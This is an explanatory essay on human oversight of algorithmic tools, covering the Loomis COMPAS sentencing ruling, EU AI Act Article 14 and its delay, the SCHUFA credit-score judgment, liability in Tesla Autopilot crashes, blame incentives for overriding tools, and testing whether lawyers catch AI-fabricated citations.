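The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates people from 1 to 10, and he scored high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the crime's seriousness, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk assessment. His sentences totaled six years in prison and five on supervision.

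Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about things like his past arrests, so he could have pointed out a wrong entry. Group data would be a problem if a score decided the sentence, but the court thought it useful alongside other facts. Taking sex into account made the forecast more accurate, and Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex.

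The court also expected judges to disregard scores that didn't fit the defendant. It cited the state corrections department's prediction that staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. That prediction isn't evidence that staff would override the tool in the right cases.

The ruling limits how judges may use the scores. They can't use one to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether supervising someone in the community would be safe. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written cautions:

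- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs facts and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant rechecking.
- Its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

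These cautions may lead a judge to trust COMPAS less, but every report carries the same ones, so they can't help the judge tell which scores are wrong. A judge who becomes more skeptical of all scores will reject more wrong scores and more right ones. The caution about minority offenders, for example, doesn't help a judge work out whether a particular Black defendant's 8 should have been a 5. The list of 21 answers is more useful for finding errors, because a defendant can spot a wrong arrest count.

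Loomis's own case gives little reason to expect warnings to work. His report already stated that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone is incarcerated. The prosecutor still presented the scores as a factor in choosing the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without them, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may be right, but people often can't tell what influenced their decisions.

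In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A judge's explanation written after the decision can't reliably show which of the two happened. A provisional sentence recorded before the judge sees the score would be better evidence, but the ruling doesn't require one. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also wrote separately, called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. A trial judge who is given a page of cautions is unlikely to understand the tool better than the justices did.

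### Europe's duty to make people aware

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in criminal justice. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

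Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it only requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible, not to reduce it. Providers also control only some of the causes. For example, a police force that gives an officer three minutes per case can undo the benefit of a well-designed screen. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign competent overseers, but the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider alone. That duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a tool usually requires knowing the right answer.

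Skitka's flight experiments suggest that knowing about automation bias helps with only some errors. An officer who knows about it might question an oddly high score but still overlook a danger that the tool missed.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks should help more than working together, since Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals. But EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities if it treats the requirement as disproportionate, even though a false match by the police can be especially harmful.

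None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, including some in policing and justice | December 2, 2027 |
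| AI in certain regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities, if their design doesn't change significantly | August 2, 2030 |

A police force could therefore use an existing risk tool for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it. The amendment left Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty on staff training. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and the delay gives the standards bodies time to add such references.

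### When a score counts as the decision

EU data protection law generally forbids basing decisions that seriously affect a person solely on automated processing. Where it allows exceptions, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. An organization might hope to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if others "draw strongly" on it when they decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from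 either one, because SCHUFA would not count as having made the decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

This is a better test than asking whether a person signed the form, because it depends on how much the score influenced the decision. But influence is hard to prove. Judges in Dane County usually agreed with the tool, even though seeing its recommendations barely changed their decisions. An organization could also have its staff make a few token overrides to appear to think independently. The ruling doesn't directly cover police risk tools either, because a separate EU directive with a similar ban governs data processing in criminal justice.

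### Does human oversight make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who co-wrote one of the online studies of risk scores described earlier, thinks oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the checking these policies require. In his view, the promise of a human check then reassures the public, helps agencies justify tools they shouldn't be using, and shifts responsibility from agencies and developers to frontline staff.

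Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that there is evidence its plan for human oversight will work. The public could then review the agency's case, which would need democratic approval.

Loomis fits Green's account fairly well, because the court's confidence that judges would disregard unsuitable scores helped it accept a tool with a secret formula. The evidence that people can't oversee tools is more mixed. In Dane County, judges on their own made fewer errors than the tool would have, and the Allegheny workers did useful checking. But mixed results support Green's proposal, since an agency can't assume that oversight will work for its own staff just because it worked elsewhere. The main risk is that a demanding approval process, which unaided judges have never had to pass, would keep out tools that are better than current practice.

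Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes other than accuracy. One is *contestation*, the chance to dispute a decision with someone who has the power to change it. The Wisconsin court discusses a 1977 death penalty case in which the sentencing judge had used information that the defense never saw. The US Supreme Court held that this denied the defendant due process, because he had no opportunity to "deny or explain" the information. Denying him that opportunity would be unfair even if the information was correct.

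The law can also require a human decision-maker to give reasons and answer for them on appeal, and a human can consider what matters about a person besides their risk. The Wisconsin court notes that sentencing also serves purposes such as retribution and deterrence, which COMPAS wasn't designed to address.

This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge, but not for relying on that person to catch wrong forecasts. The argument also depends on defendants getting a real hearing, and the very short bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city gave them little chance to contest anything.

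### Who is responsible when the car is steering?

The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for watching the road because the system isn't designed to handle everything on it. Traffic law, like the engineering definition of Level 2, generally treats the person at the wheel as the driver. That person has a clear duty to prevent a crash, but the duty doesn't make people better at monitoring.

In her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* in March 2026, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that decades of research show humans are "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". She cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the traffic themselves. She also said she avoids lane centering in her own car because she knows she will get distracted.

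The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a complex system fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged the test operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at a phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But in Elish's view, blaming the operator can distract from the company's decision to depend on one person's constant attention.

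A jury divided the blame differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. When he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that he had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

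In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award against Tesla included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The driver bore most of the fault, but more than 80% of what Tesla owes is punitive damages rather than its share of the compensation.

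Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief in July arguing that the verdict would wrongly require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. If the court does neither, they want the punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

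The Chamber's objection has some force, since a jury looking back at one crash may underestimate the drawbacks of a different design. But industry practice is a weak defense if the whole industry depends on drivers to do something they do badly. The San Antonio driver was already risking his life by looking away from the road, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably not have made him more attentive. Ford could have changed how its system monitored him. Making manufacturers pay some of the cost gives them a reason to improve the parts of the system they control.

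### How blame changes reliance

Professionals also have to consider what will happen to them if a decision goes wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a chance *p* that a tool's recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the blame for following wrong advice and *D* the blame for departing from right advice. Someone who only wants to avoid blame will override the tool when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *F*), as long as at least one kind of mistake brings blame.

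| Who gets blamed | Override the tool when its chance of being wrong is |
|---|---|
| Only those who wrongly depart from it | Never |
| Both, but nine times as much for wrongly departing | Above 90% |
| Both equally | Above 50% |
| Only those who wrongly follow it | Above zero |

A professional who is blamed only for overriding a tool will follow it even when it is probably wrong. Requiring staff to record a reason every time they override the tool, but never when they follow it, could encourage this. The opposite rule would make people reject good advice at the slightest doubt.

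Equal blame gives the most accurate decisions if both mistakes are equally harmful, but only if people can estimate *p*. Experts often overestimate their own accuracy. If they are blamed for every bad outcome, whatever the tool recommended, following the tool gives them no protection, and an overconfident expert may ignore it.

Whether judges are blamed for a mistake also depends on whether the public can see it. Needless detentions usually go unnoticed, so judges have a reason to follow recommendations to detain and ignore recommendations to release. A recommendation to release can partly offset this if it lets the judge share the blame, as Albright suggests.

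### Measuring whether lawyers catch errors

Courts now face the same problem with lawyers who use AI to draft documents. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents involving AI "hallucinations", such as citations to cases that don't exist. A New York policy that took effect in June 2026 includes a model rule that judges may adopt. The rule requires people who use AI to understand each tool's capabilities and limitations, review their filings carefully, and make sure nothing in them is fabricated. By signing a filing, they certify that they have done this review.

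Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, objects that these rules require careful review without evidence about how much review is enough. Courts and bar associations instead prescribe training, checklists and written policies. One law firm already had a policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

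Williams proposes basing the rules on evidence of appropriate reliance. For a given tool and task, researchers would measure how often people accept correct output and how often they catch errors. Courts and lawyers would also need current figures on how often each tool makes each kind of mistake. A lawyer could then check a tool's citations closely but spend less time checking its output on tasks where it is reliable.

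Suppose researchers plant 20 false citations among 180 real ones. A lawyer who catches 15 of the false ones and keeps 171 of the real ones has caught 75% of the errors and accepted 95% of the correct output. These rates are simpler than RAIR and RSR because they don't require the lawyer to give an answer before seeing the tool's answer. That requirement makes little sense when the tool writes the first draft.

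Omissions are much harder to test for than false citations. A lawyer can look up a citation, but nothing in a draft shows that an important precedent is missing. Williams points out that finding such an omission means redoing the research the tool was supposed to save. A lawyer could therefore do very well on the citation test and still file a brief that misses the controlling case.

Planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones. People missed most road hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one, so if 1% of a good tool's citations are false, a test in which 10% are false may make lawyers look more vigilant than they are at work. At the 1% rate, a test with 20 false citations would need 2,000 citations in all. Researchers might have to repeat the test whenever the tool changes, and Williams notes that a tool can change while keeping the same name.
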